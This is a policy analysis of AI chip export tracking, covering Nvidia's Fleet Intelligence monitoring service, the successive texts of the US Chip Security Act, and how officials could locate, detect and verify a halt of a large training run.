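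Whether Nvidia's employees may look up a particular customer's chips depends on the company's contracts and internal rules. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software. Nvidia says it will gather anonymous data about faults from all installations, which could help it predict breakdowns but would be of little use for tracing a missing chip.

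World Journal's first statement is right in another sense, because the service cannot find smuggled chips by itself. It lists only the servers that customers have enrolled, so a chip in an unenrolled server in China never appears. Someone would have to compare the list with sales records to notice that the chip was missing. If Nvidia's partners had sold a company 10,000 GPUs and only 9,000 were on the dashboard, an investigator could ask about the other 1,000.

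The customer decides which outsiders can see the dashboard. Since version 1.3, an administrator has been able to invite another organisation as either a "Cloud Provider" or a "Viewer", according to Nvidia's *Cross-Organizational Data Sharing*. Nvidia designed the feature so that companies renting servers could get help from their cloud provider when something breaks. A neocloud could presumably invite BIS as a Viewer, but the instructions describe no way for an official to gain access without an invitation.

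Officials could also ask customers for an inventory report. Since version 1.5, customers have been able to request one as a PDF with Nvidia's digital signature, which shows that the report came from Nvidia's service and that nobody has edited it since. The signature can't show that the list is complete, because customers can limit the report to chosen zones, groups or labels. An auditor would need to know which filters the customer used.

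Version 1.6 made all Fleet Intelligence data available through an API, a connection that lets other programs request data automatically. With a customer's permission, BIS could use the API to receive a continuous feed. Nvidia already has most of the technical parts of a reporting system. The missing part is a rule about who must open the connection and what they must send through it.

Past data may be as useful as current data in a smuggling case. Fleet Intelligence keeps data for 365 days by default, though customers can change this, according to Nvidia's *Settings*. If a server disappeared from the dashboard in March, an investigator could still find out in October when it last reported, which chips it contained and what IP address it used. But a year leaves little margin, since the Gigabyte servers reportedly found in Shanghai had left for Malaysia about a year earlier.

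### Choosing a recipient

The owner, Nvidia, an independent auditor or BIS could each be responsible for reading the reports and raising the alarm.

| Recipient | Speed | Trust | Legal access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Minutes | Knows its customers and their jobs, but is the company under inspection | Already has the data |
| Nvidia | Minutes, if its staff may look | Has the reference values and some sales records, but profits from selling chips | Depends on its contract with the customer |
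| Accredited auditor | Minutes with a live feed, weeks with site visits | Good if the owner cannot freely choose or dismiss it | Needs a contract or a licence condition |
| BIS | Depends on who supplies the data | Has no sales to protect and can impose penalties, but has few staff | Strong over American companies, weaker over foreign owners |

An honest owner would be the quickest source in an emergency, because a government could telephone it and it is the only one of the four that normally knows which customer is using which chips. But an owner that has diverted chips would have more reason than the other three to conceal it.

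Nvidia is almost as well placed, but it has a stake in what the data show. In October 2026, its spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that smuggling was "a nonfactor". Six weeks later, Huang told senators he believed people were smuggling Nvidia's chips. The company may have changed its mind honestly, but a government that relied on its reading of the data would first have been told that smuggling didn't matter.

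An auditor could protect trade secrets better than either of the other outside recipients. It could examine a company's usage data and customer list, then tell BIS only that 10,000 chips were present and that no customer was over the rental limit. BIS would have to accredit auditors and check their work, and the auditors would need enough technical staff to recognise an altered agent.

BIS can act on what it learns, but sending it all the data would not help much. At eight GPUs per server, 100,000 chips would fill 12,500 servers, which would together send 18 million sets of readings a day at the default rate. Software would have to pass on only the exceptions, such as a server that has stopped reporting or moved to a new network, and someone would have to be on duty to respond. In the Megaspeed case, 18 months passed between Commerce's request for sales records and the Entity List decision.

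A combination would work better than any one of the four. Nvidia could run the automatic checks and send exceptions to BIS, while an auditor regularly tested a sample of chips to check that Nvidia was not missing or withholding problems. Foreign owners would still have to accept that an American company and an American agency could see into their data centres.

Sometimes one company designs, owns and operates the chips. Reuters reported in May 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google tracks its own AI chips and others across its data centres for security reasons. This suggests that tracking a large fleet is practical for a company that controls the buildings and the network and has no reason to deceive itself. Google's records would be useful to a government, but it would be relying on the company it wanted to check.

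### The dispute over backdoors

The strongest public reaction to chip tracking came from China, before Nvidia had announced any tracking product. In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden way for someone other than the owner to access or control a device. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips.

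Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In a blog post a few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, also rejected kill switches, which would let someone turn chips off remotely. He compared them to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device meant to let the US government listen to encrypted calls. Researchers found security flaws in that chip. Reber made an exception for optional software that the user controls, such as a feature for finding a lost phone.

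Chinese officials had other reasons to discourage purchases of the H20, since they want Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Their questions are therefore weak evidence of a backdoor, but they show that even a proposal to track chips can reduce an American company's sales.

When Nvidia announced the monitoring service in December 2025, it repeated that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. The agent is consistent with that statement, because customers install it themselves and can inspect its code, and it can read a GPU's settings but not change them. Since 30 November 2026, though, foreign neoclouds have not had a free choice about installing the agent, so for them it is no longer the optional software that Reber defended. It is still not a backdoor, because the GPU's owner knows it is there and it cannot control the chip.

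Software that is not a backdoor can still have security flaws. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a Washington policy group, has warned that location features could create new vulnerabilities. Operators use a related Nvidia tool, the DCGM Exporter, to monitor their own GPUs, and some had left it open to the internet without a password. According to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026), the Israeli security company Lava found more than 12,000 GPUs this way, belonging to nearly 300 organisations. Lava could read the GPUs' exact models and identifiers, and nearly 60 percent were idle when it looked.

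Lava also found that an attacker could crash the monitoring without logging in, because of a flaw in the exporter that Nvidia has since fixed. A similar flaw in a government reporting system could cut off the reports when officials needed them.

The carelessly exposed monitoring tools also supported the other side of the argument, because they gave outsiders a lead on possible smuggling that the operators would probably not have volunteered. The GPUs included 32 B300s, a recent Blackwell chip, at internet addresses that appeared to be in China. Lava warned that the addresses did not prove where the chips were or that anyone had broken export rules.

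Unlike the exporter, Fleet Intelligence's agent sends data out to Nvidia and, on an ordinary server, accepts only local connections by default. This makes an accidental leak from one data centre less likely. But it also puts many customers' data in one place, so someone who broke into Nvidia's service could learn where each cluster is, what it contains and how busy it has been over the past year.

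Supporters of location checks can reply that finding a chip doesn't require the powers people fear in a backdoor. The timed exchange in the IAPS design reveals nothing about the customer's model or data, and it can't be used to turn the chip off. The reply is convincing for a system limited to this exchange. New firmware could contain a mistake, but so could any update Nvidia already issues.

The reply is less complete for Fleet Intelligence, which collects far more than location. The main risks are surveillance and data theft, and Nvidia could reduce them by collecting less data and deleting it sooner. An export audit needs only each chip's identity and location, perhaps once a day. A government that wanted warning of a dangerous training run would also need minute-by-minute usage data. Collecting that data would make the system more useful in an emergency, but it would also strengthen the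 objection.

Reber's case against kill switches applies fully only to fail-closed designs, in which a chip stops or slows unless it regularly receives a valid authorisation. Someone who stole the authorising key could threaten to stop chips in every country that used them, and a broken server could stop them by accident. A read-only location check carries neither risk. However, the Chinese regulator raised tracking and remote shutdown together, and a buyer in China may see little difference between them if the American company that provides the location check also writes the chip's firmware updates.

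## What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would make checks on AI chips a legal condition of exporting them, whereas Nvidia can relax or drop its own tracking requirement whenever it chooses. Congress had not passed the bill by 3 December 2026, and its sponsors have rewritten it several times. The first version would have required location verification for every exported advanced chip within six months. The later versions would give the Commerce Department a year and let it accept an auditor's visit instead.

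### How the text changed

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025. A week later Representative Bill Huizenga, also a Republican, introduced the House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) with seven co-sponsors from both parties. The two bills are nearly identical, except that only Cotton's would have the Department of Commerce coordinate its later studies with the Secretary of Defense. Under both bills, an advanced chip would need a "chip security mechanism" that verifies its location before anyone could export it, re-export it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it to a new user within a foreign country.

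In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee replaced this text and approved the new version by 42 votes to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions. Huizenga then revised the bill again and offered it in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

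| | May 2025 bills | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an exported chip needs | Location verification | One of several mechanisms, including audits and timed pings | Audits, company certifications, timed pings or another method Commerce accepts |
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
| Reports to BIS | Required when a licence holder has credible information about diversion or tampering | Required when a check cannot confirm that a chip has stayed out of a forbidden country | Commerce may require reports of failed checks |
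| Government record of chip locations and users | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Due after 1 year | Due after 2 years | Due after 2 years |

Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, lengthened the deadlines. She may be right, but Huizenga had already proposed one year before the committee's rewrite, in an amendment that the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) posted at the end of August 2025. The association's public criticism of the bill came at least six months later, in March 2026.

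The sponsors have always presented the bill as a measure against smuggling. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it, the chairman, Brian Mast, said the country needed confidence that exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military", according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). As an incentive for exporters, the May 2025 bills anticipate larger and faster shipments to partner countries once the checks are working, and the June amendment would have Commerce recommend where it could loosen export controls for chips that have a mechanism.

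### What would count as a check

The June amendment puts "or" between the mechanisms it accepts, so Commerce could satisfy the law by requiring only audits. It could also set different requirements for different regions and companies, such as timed pings for small cloud companies in Southeast Asia and a yearly inventory for a large one in Germany.

News reports often describe a stricter bill than the June amendment. Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026), in *UPDATE 6-US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*, wrote that the bill would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced processors. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* mentions location trackers on some chips. These descriptions fit the 2025 bills, but if Congress passes something like the June amendment, Commerce could implement it without tracking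 any chips electronically.

An audit shows which chips are in a building on the day of the visit. The bill calls for "periodic" audits but sets no interval. Rehman objects that an owner who knows the date can move incriminating equipment out beforehand. She says she has no legal experience and did not research the bill deeply, but the dummy servers in the Super Micro case support her objection. Commerce's regulations could reduce this risk by requiring short-notice visits and having auditors test a sample of chips cryptographically.

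The second option is a company's own certification that it can account for all its chips. The amendment calls this an "attestation", but it is unrelated to the signed statements that chips produce. The option is open to companies with headquarters in the United States, their subsidiaries, and others that Commerce considers reliable. Commerce would first have to determine that the American company keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including during repairs and disposal. The option seems designed for large American cloud companies with their own data centres abroad. Those companies are among the few that could host a frontier training run outside the United States, and the government might receive only their regular written assurance that no chips were missing.

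Ping-based verification is the only method on the list that could give the government a chip's approximate location within minutes. The amendment specifies a trusted landmark server and secure software or firmware. It would leave Commerce to decide by regulation how often the server must check, how quickly a reply must arrive, and whether the GPU itself must sign the timed reply. A weak rule on signing would allow a server in Malaysia to reply on behalf of a GPU in China.

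The later texts also require less information about location. The 2025 bills would make a licence holder report credible information that a chip was anywhere other than the place on its licence. Under the March and June texts, the mechanism has to show only whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern". The June amendment defines this as a country under an American arms embargo or any other country that Commerce names. A chip licensed for Malaysia that turned up in Thailand would be reportable under the 2025 bills but would pass the later check. The narrower check costs less because it needs far fewer landmarks, but the government would learn much less about where the chips are.

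### Which chips, and when

The 2025 bills identify the chips and computers they cover by export classification number, the code BIS uses to sort controlled goods. The main ones are 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. The June amendment uses similar codes but covers only products that companies design or market for data centres, and it leaves out general-purpose CPUs and the chips in network switches. The narrower scope should make little difference to coverage of frontier training runs, because developers use data-centre accelerators for them. The duty would fall on companies that design chips, such as Nvidia, and not on the factories that make them.

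If the president signed the defence bill on 31 December 2026 with the June text in it, Commerce would have 210 days, until late July 2027, to send Congress its recommended mechanisms. It would have to propose regulations by late September and issue a final rule by the end of the year. Under the 2025 bills, the requirement would have been in force by the end of June 2027, six months earlier, and two 90-day training runs could take place in that time.

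These deadlines are maximums, so Commerce can act sooner, and Rehman wants the public to press it to do so. But the first rule must use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. If a much better method became practical in spring 2027, the government might not require it until the second round of rules.

The second round could last until the end of 2030. Commerce would have until the end of 2028 to study stronger mechanisms and could then take two more years to require them. The 2025 bills allowed the same two years after the study, but they scheduled the study a year earlier and required Commerce to impose any mechanism it found appropriate ("shall"), while the March and June texts would only permit it to do so ("may").

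The requirement would also not cover most chips already abroad. It applies when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so a cluster that stays in the same data centre with the same owner would apparently never need a mechanism. Older clusters would come under the law only as owners resold or moved their chips.

### Reports and records

The 2025 bills would require a licence holder to report promptly to the head of BIS if it obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. A company would have little to report if it rarely checked its chips.

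The committee changed this in March. Its final rule includes a duty to inform BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern. This is a much better trigger because companies would have to report an unanswered check even if nobody knew where the chip was. They would also have to report tampering and attempts to falsify a location. Companies would first get a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism.

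In June, the bill's wording changed from "includes" to "may include", so Commerce could issue a final rule that doesn't require anyone to report failed checks. A government that wanted warning from these reports would lose more from this change than from the longer deadlines, because the deadlines only delay the rule, while optional reports may never be made.

None of the three texts sets a reporting deadline in hours or days. "Promptly" and "reasonable time" suit an investigation that lasts months. How soon a missing chip is reported also depends on the verification mechanism. If a site's only check is a yearly audit, its chips could disappear the day after an audit, and there would be no failed check to report for almost a year.

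The June amendment would require Commerce to ask the public who should report and how companies should share the information securely. Commerce would also have to explain how the rule works in countries whose laws restrict sending data abroad, and be flexible where those laws require it. A foreign data centre willing to report might still need its own government's permission to send the details.

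Every version of the bill would let Commerce keep a record of exported chips, with the location and current user of each. The June amendment widens the group of people who must supply information for this record. In 2025 the group was anyone with an export licence or other authorisation. It now includes people involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or physically guarding exported chips, so Commerce could question the distributors and resellers that currently lose track of them. Anyone who broke the rules would face the same penalties as for other export violations.

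Rehman thinks Commerce should have to keep the record, because it would help enforcement now and could help verify a future AI treaty. The record would be worth keeping even without a treaty, because pings are of little use without a list of chips and their owners. Commerce would have to start the record well before an emergency, since it could not collect thousands of companies' inventories in a day.

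### Chips inside the United States

The duty does not cover chips in American data centres. In every version, it applies only when someone exports a chip to a foreign country, re-exports it, or transfers it within a foreign country, so a sale from Nvidia to a cloud company in Texas would not trigger it. The 2025 bills only imply this through their definitions, but the June amendment adds that nothing in it directs Commerce to apply any requirement to covered chips in the United States.

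The Act would give officials more information about a chip cluster in Norway than about one in Texas. If an American developer trained a frontier model in Texas, the Act would not require anyone to check the location of the chips, report a failed check or give the Commerce Department an inventory.

The record could also mislead officials about a developer with sites in several countries. If a developer had 150,000 chips in the United States and 50,000 in Malaysia, a complete record of its exported chips would include only the 50,000. Anyone who used that number to calculate the developer's maximum computation over 90 days would get a quarter of the true figure. Officials would have to combine the record with sales data or inspections from inside the United States, and the Act provides for neither.

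If Commerce required pings and Nvidia added the function to the firmware it ships worldwide, chips in the United States would probably be able to respond to landmark servers too. Their owners would not have to connect them, but Congress could require it later without waiting for new hardware. That option could be an indirect benefit of requiring pings, because audits and company certifications would not give chips this capability.

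### Workload checks and kill switches

The 2025 bills list workload verification among the methods Commerce must study for the second round of rules. Commerce would have to examine whether the methods work, what they cost, whether they slow the chips or create security flaws, and how much it would cost to defeat them at scale. The workload verification item is the only part of the original bill that deals directly with what chips are computing.

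The June amendment keeps the same study but drops workload verification from the list. Commerce could still include it under a general heading for methods that prevent "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips, but would no longer have to. That heading is also a poor fit for a developer training on its own legally exported chips, because nothing about that use is unauthorised.

The 2025 bills would also have required Commerce to study ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function, which could have led to a method for slowing or disabling smuggled chips. The June amendment drops this requirement too and says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability. Its examples are a kill switch and geofencing, which makes a device stop working outside a permitted area.

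The amendment has similar wording for location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. Commerce would therefore probably rely on security features already in the chips. That works for Hopper and Blackwell but helps little with A100 cards that lack the extra security chip.

These clauses say that the Act does not direct Commerce to require such mechanisms, but they do not ban them, and another clause preserves the department's existing enforcement powers. A future administration might argue that it could impose a kill switch under another export law. It would have to explain why Congress had specifically said it was not asking for kill switches, and chipmakers would probably challenge the requirement in court.

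The amendment would also let Commerce waive any requirement after finding that the mechanisms unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security interests, and that its other powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips outside the rules. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative justification.

### What the options would cost

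The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expects the committee's version to cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) bases this estimate on ten more full-time employees at BIS, at an average of $240,000 a year each. Together they would cost $2.4 million a year, a little over 1 percent of BIS's 2025 budget.

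CBO lists the ten employees' tasks as finishing the regulations, processing licence applications, looking for unlicensed exporters and writing the reports to Congress. The list does not include running landmark servers or responding to alerts at night. Keeping one desk staffed around the clock takes about five people working ordinary hours, so an emergency desk would occupy half of the ten.

CBO also says that private companies' costs would stay below $214 million, the threshold above which federal law treats a mandate as large. That estimate covers only companies that need no export licence but would have to give Commerce information on request. CBO does not count new licence conditions as mandates, because companies have no right to an export licence. The estimate therefore excludes what the mechanisms would cost the industry, such as the cost of auditing data centres, writing firmware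 or running a landmark network.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the landmark servers for ping-based checks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which gives a partial estimate of the cost of this method. Once the network exists, checking each chip every hour costs little more than checking it every month.

Audits can compete with the landmark network on price only if they are infrequent, because every visit adds to the cost. If two inspectors spent a week at each site and cost as much as the BIS employees in CBO's estimate, one visit would cost about $9,200 in pay. Visiting 500 sites twice a year would occupy about 40 inspectors and cost about $9.2 million before travel, which is within the range for the landmark network. Monthly visits would cost about $55 million. The number of sites and the length of a visit are assumptions, but the comparison holds for any large set of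 data centres.

Company certifications are probably the cheapest option for everyone, since a well-run cloud company already keeps an inventory. They are also the weakest evidence, because the government relies on the company's word.

A landmark network with a few surprise audits is probably the cheapest way to give officials independent evidence. The pings would cover the large majority of chips at a nearly fixed cost, so auditors could concentrate on sites with failed checks and a random sample of the rest. The June amendment would allow this, since it accepts combinations of mechanisms.

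### Whether the mandate is feasible

The sponsors said in May 2025 that the necessary technology existed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and one of the bill's original co-sponsors, says Nvidia told him privately that chip tracking is feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his November interview with MIT Technology Review. According to Foster, Nvidia's representatives never put anything in writing, but in technical discussions their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this.

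Foster wants the bill to pass, and his account of an unrecorded conversation would be weak evidence on its own. Nvidia's tracking programme makes his account more credible, because a company that thought location checks were impossible would be unlikely to impose them on foreign cloud companies.

The association had a better case for "untested" than for "infeasible", because nobody has published a large trial of timed GPU signatures. It also represents companies whose chips may have weaker security features than Nvidia's. Nvidia's engineers could be right that they can build the software, and the association could also be right that nobody knows how often it would wrongly flag an honest data centre.

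The bill's wording much weakens the objection, though, because Commerce may require only feasible techniques. The March text adds "to the maximum extent practicable", and the June amendment ties the rule to recommendations that must be technically feasible and cost-effective. If pings did not work in some region, Commerce could use audits there.

### Where the bill stands

Huizenga submitted his June amendment to the House Rules Committee, which decides what the House may vote on. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July, probably without the amendment. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* covers the bill's technology provisions, including AI incident reporting and quantum computing, but does not mention chip security. In November, Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, described the chip restrictions as part of the Senate's version. Neither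 proves that the House bill left the amendment out, since a summary can omit provisions and Jeffries did not say what the House bill lacked.

The Senate's version of the defense bill does include the Chip Security Act, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more control over chip exports, and the Match Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). The full Senate had not debated that version by late July, because a vote to begin debate had failed 50 to 46 on July 14. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026) still compared the House bill with the draft from the Senate Armed Services Committee.

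Negotiators from the two chambers have to agree on a single text. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers circulated revised wording for the chip measures in November, so the June amendment may already be out of date. The main points to look for in the final act are whether reports of failed checks are mandatory, whether audits alone are enough, and whether chips in the United States are still excluded.

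Support for a chip provision grew quickly after the Huang scandal. Both Jeffries and the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, have backed adding restrictions to the final bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His committee handles export-control legislation.

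President Trump had not endorsed the measures as of 11 November, although his officials had begun working with Congress on some of them. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, also told Marketplace that the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing was up to 65 percent. His estimate covers the whole group of bills, so it is weak evidence of the Chip Security Act's own chances.

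If the negotiators leave the Act out and Congress does not pass it separately, it will lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. Elizabeth Warren, who is due to replace Scott as head of the Banking Committee, has already called on Congress to pass the export-control bills and on Nvidia not to lobby against them.

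## What location and usage reports could show in an emergency

If a government gets convincing evidence that someone is training a dangerous model on tens of thousands of chips, officials will want to find the run and have it stopped. To find it, they need to know which sites have enough chips, whether the chips are on and working together, and whether the work is training. After ordering a halt, they need to know whether the run has stopped and whether it has started again elsewhere.

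### Finding the run

A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 32,000 H100s working at 40 percent of peak speed for 90 days. With an up-to-date registry that links each chip to a site, officials could list every site of that size in seconds. Landmark servers could then challenge a sample of the chips and confirm within minutes that they were still in the right region. Without a registry, officials would have to ask companies for their inventories, which could take weeks.

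The list should also include smaller sites, because a developer could link several of them or use one to finish a run that is nearly complete. The last tenth of this run would take nine days on 32,000 chips or 45 days on 6,400.

Calling a well-known developer may be faster than checking any registry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) argues that governments can focus on the five to ten biggest companies because frontier training is so expensive. Under its proposal, developers would notify the government before starting a frontier run, so officials would know whom to call.

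Notification doesn't help when a developer hides a training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using records from data-centre suppliers, satellite and infrared images, and inspections of suspicious sites to look for undeclared clusters. These methods don't rely on reports from the chips, but an underwater or otherwise well-hidden data centre would be hard to find this way, as would many small clusters training one model together.

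Finding out whether chips are switched on is easier. A valid answer to a fresh challenge shows that a chip has power, and a landmark network could collect answers from a whole site within minutes. Officials could use Fleet Intelligence's minute-by-minute load and power readings to learn whether the chips are busy, if the site's owner had installed the program and not falsified the readings. An electricity meter would be a good check on them.

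Belfield describes another way to test whether chips are busy, which he credits to a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit. An auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that doesn't answer in time may be working on an undeclared run. The auditor learns nothing about the work. The challenge would presumably have to be demanding enough to compete with the chip's other work, so it could not also serve as a location check, which needs a quick answer. A slow connection could also make an idle chip look busy.

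Records from the network switches or a comparison of the chips' activity would be better evidence than location data that chips are working together. Signal delay is too imprecise to show that they are in the same building. Kimpson and colleagues note that every training step waits for the slowest GPU, so one faulty or overheating chip slows the whole run. If thousands of chips slowed, stopped and restarted together over several hours, they would probably be doing one job. Readings once a minute might be enough to show this, but nobody appears to have published a test on a large cluster.

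A power meter for the whole building could detect training. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, five minutes was usually enough to detect an undisguised run. They also tested runs disguised by varying the amount of work in each step. With one version of the disguise, their program caught 68 percent of runs within an hour, 95 percent within three hours and all within six. With a better version, it caught 44 percent within an hour, 75 percent within six hours and 87 percent within a day. Watching longer would have caught almost none of the rest.

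Other regular loads could set off the alarm, such as automated requests sent to a model at fixed intervals, or equipment that a control system switches on and off. Officials could reasonably use an alarm to decide where to send inspectors, but it would be weak grounds for shutting a company down.

Reinforcement learning may be harder to recognise. The model attempts tasks, and the developer's software adjusts it according to how well it did. The attempts use the chips in much the same way as serving customers does, so the cluster may switch between the training and serving patterns that detection programs try to tell apart. Kimpson and colleagues modelled the steady cycle of ordinary large-scale training, so their results may not apply to reinforcement learning.

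### Confirming that it has stopped

Confirming that a run has halted is harder than detecting it, because one busy cluster can show that a run exists, while confirming a halt requires evidence about every chip that could be continuing it.

If the government orders a company to idle every chip at a site, the site's power draw should fall steeply, and an electricity meter would show this within minutes. If the order lets the company keep serving customers, its chips may draw almost as much power as before, and officials would again have to distinguish training from other work.

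If the site were allowed to keep serving customers, 13 percent of the best-disguised training runs in the simulations would have gone a day without setting off the power meter's alarm. The disguise would still slow the developer down, because the same chips would take nearly twice as long to finish training the model.

Developers regularly save a copy of the model during training so that they can continue after a fault. They could use the same copy to restart training that had been halted, so officials would have to keep watching for as long as the halt was meant to last.

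Officials would have to watch other sites too, because the developer can copy the saved model to another cluster without moving any chips. At 100 gigabits a second, a ten-terabyte copy takes about 13 minutes. Moving thousands of chips is slower, and location checks could reveal it, but they would miss the copy because every chip at both sites would still be in its registered place. To notice the transfer, officials would need usage data from the second site showing that thousands of chips there had suddenly become busy.

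### Checking a sample of chips

Officials don't have to check every chip to learn something about a site. If a certain share of the chips is breaking the halt and officials pick chips at random, the chance of missing all the violators is:

chance of missing them = (1 − share breaking the halt)^(number of chips checked)

If 5 percent of the chips at a site are violating the halt, checking 59 gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. The same chance requires checking 299 chips if 1 percent are in violation, and 2,995 if 0.1 percent are. These numbers hardly depend on the site's size as long as the site is much larger than the sample, so in the 5 percent case, 59 chips are enough for a site with 10,000 chips or one with 100,000.

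Even a small share of a large site's chips has a lot of computing power, so it matters what share officials decide to look for. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 5 percent of the chips (5,000) could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, which is more than the threshold in the EU's AI Act. One percent could perform about 3 × 10²⁴ in the same period.

The calculation assumes every sampled chip reports its activity accurately. If half the chips breaking the halt could falsely report that they were idle, officials would need to check 119 chips instead of 59 to have the same chance of catching a violation involving 5 percent of chips. If all of them could, no sample would be large enough. The registry must also be complete, since officials can't sample a chip that isn't in it.

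A clean sample means that officials would probably have caught a violation if 5 percent or more of the chips had been used in violation of the halt. It doesn't mean there is a 95 percent chance that the run has stopped. Officials would also need to repeat the check at unpredictable times, because a developer who knew the schedule could pause the run during each check.

False alarms are also a problem. The program that Rahman and Tajdari built to recognise training from chip readings wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of other work as training. If officials used it on 59 chips that were all serving customers, they would expect about two false alarms, with an 84 percent chance of at least one. Sampling therefore works best when the halt requires the chips to be idle, which is easier to check. The chips would still have to stay switched on, because a chip without power can't sign an answer.

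Officials would want a signed record of how much work each chip has done since the halt began. Today's chips can't yet provide that, but they can sign a statement of their identity. *EnclaveX* measured 1.16 seconds for a full attestation, so checking 299 chips one after another would take about six minutes. This would help show whether the chips were still there, but not whether they had stopped training.

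Avellar and Grunewald describe a physical version of the sample. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to an American embassy, consulate or trade office. The short deadline would make it difficult to fetch a chip from another country in time. The burden on owners should be small. In a study Avellar and Grunewald cite, 0.45 percent of data-centre GPUs needed replacing each year, so a site with 100,000 chips would replace 59 in about seven weeks anyway. The method could show within two days whether many chips had left the country, but not what they were doing before someone unplugged them.

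### Today's software, the bill and fuller systems

Officials could learn very different amounts from Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, the checks in the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act, and the fuller systems researchers have proposed for international agreements.

| What officials need to know | Fleet Intelligence today | Chip Security Act, June 2026 text | Fuller proposed systems |
|---|---|---|---|
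| Which sites have enough chips | Hourly inventory of enrolled servers, if the customer shares it | Optional record of exported chips | Registry of all AI chips, confirmed by inspectors |
| Whether the chips are on | Within about a minute | Within minutes if Commerce requires pings, otherwise at the next audit | Continuously |
| Whether they are working together | Possibly, after hours of comparing their activity | No | Signed records of which chips are connected |
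| Whether the work is training | Possibly, but untested at one reading a minute | No | Minutes to a day with power meters, or from signed job records |
| Whether it has stopped | Load falls within about a minute, if the readings are genuine | No | Yes, for chips that the system covers |
| Whether it has moved | A changed network address is a clue about the chips, not the model | Chips only, and only if they go to a forbidden country | Chips and possibly the model, if devices record all outgoing traffic |

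Fleet Intelligence would be the most useful of these in an emergency this winter, because it already exists and collects usage data every minute. But BIS would need the owner's permission or a new rule to see the data. The Act would give the government firmer legal powers but less information about what the chips are doing. To get both, the government could require exporters' customers to share their Fleet Intelligence data, though that would go well beyond the June text.

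Fuller reporting systems depend on hardware that nobody has installed at scale. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how data centres with secure FlexHEG processors could produce records of a training run that other countries could check. The records could include the model's size and the amount of computation and data used. If a data centre kept such records routinely, investigators could later use them to check a company's account of an incident during training.

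*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Ansari, 2025) proposes a global "Compute Pause Button" to prevent training runs above an agreed size. Its main tools are computation limits that stop a chip when it reaches them, licences that work offline, and chip registries. Ansari acknowledges that the proposal depends on political will, international cooperation and technical safeguards that are ready in time. It is more useful as a list of what a global halt would need than as a plan for an emergency in the next few years.

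### Gaps in coverage

Domestic sites are the largest gap for the United States. Nvidia requires tracking only from cloud companies abroad, and the Act does not cover chips that stay in the country. In an emergency at a site in Texas, officials could send inspectors the same day if they had the legal authority to enter, but they could not learn from either system which site to visit.

Fleet Intelligence also covers only Nvidia's chips, so a government would need Google's or Amazon's records to learn about a run on those companies' own chips. Information about a Chinese manufacturer's chips would be even harder to get, since neither American export law nor Nvidia's contracts would let officials require reports.

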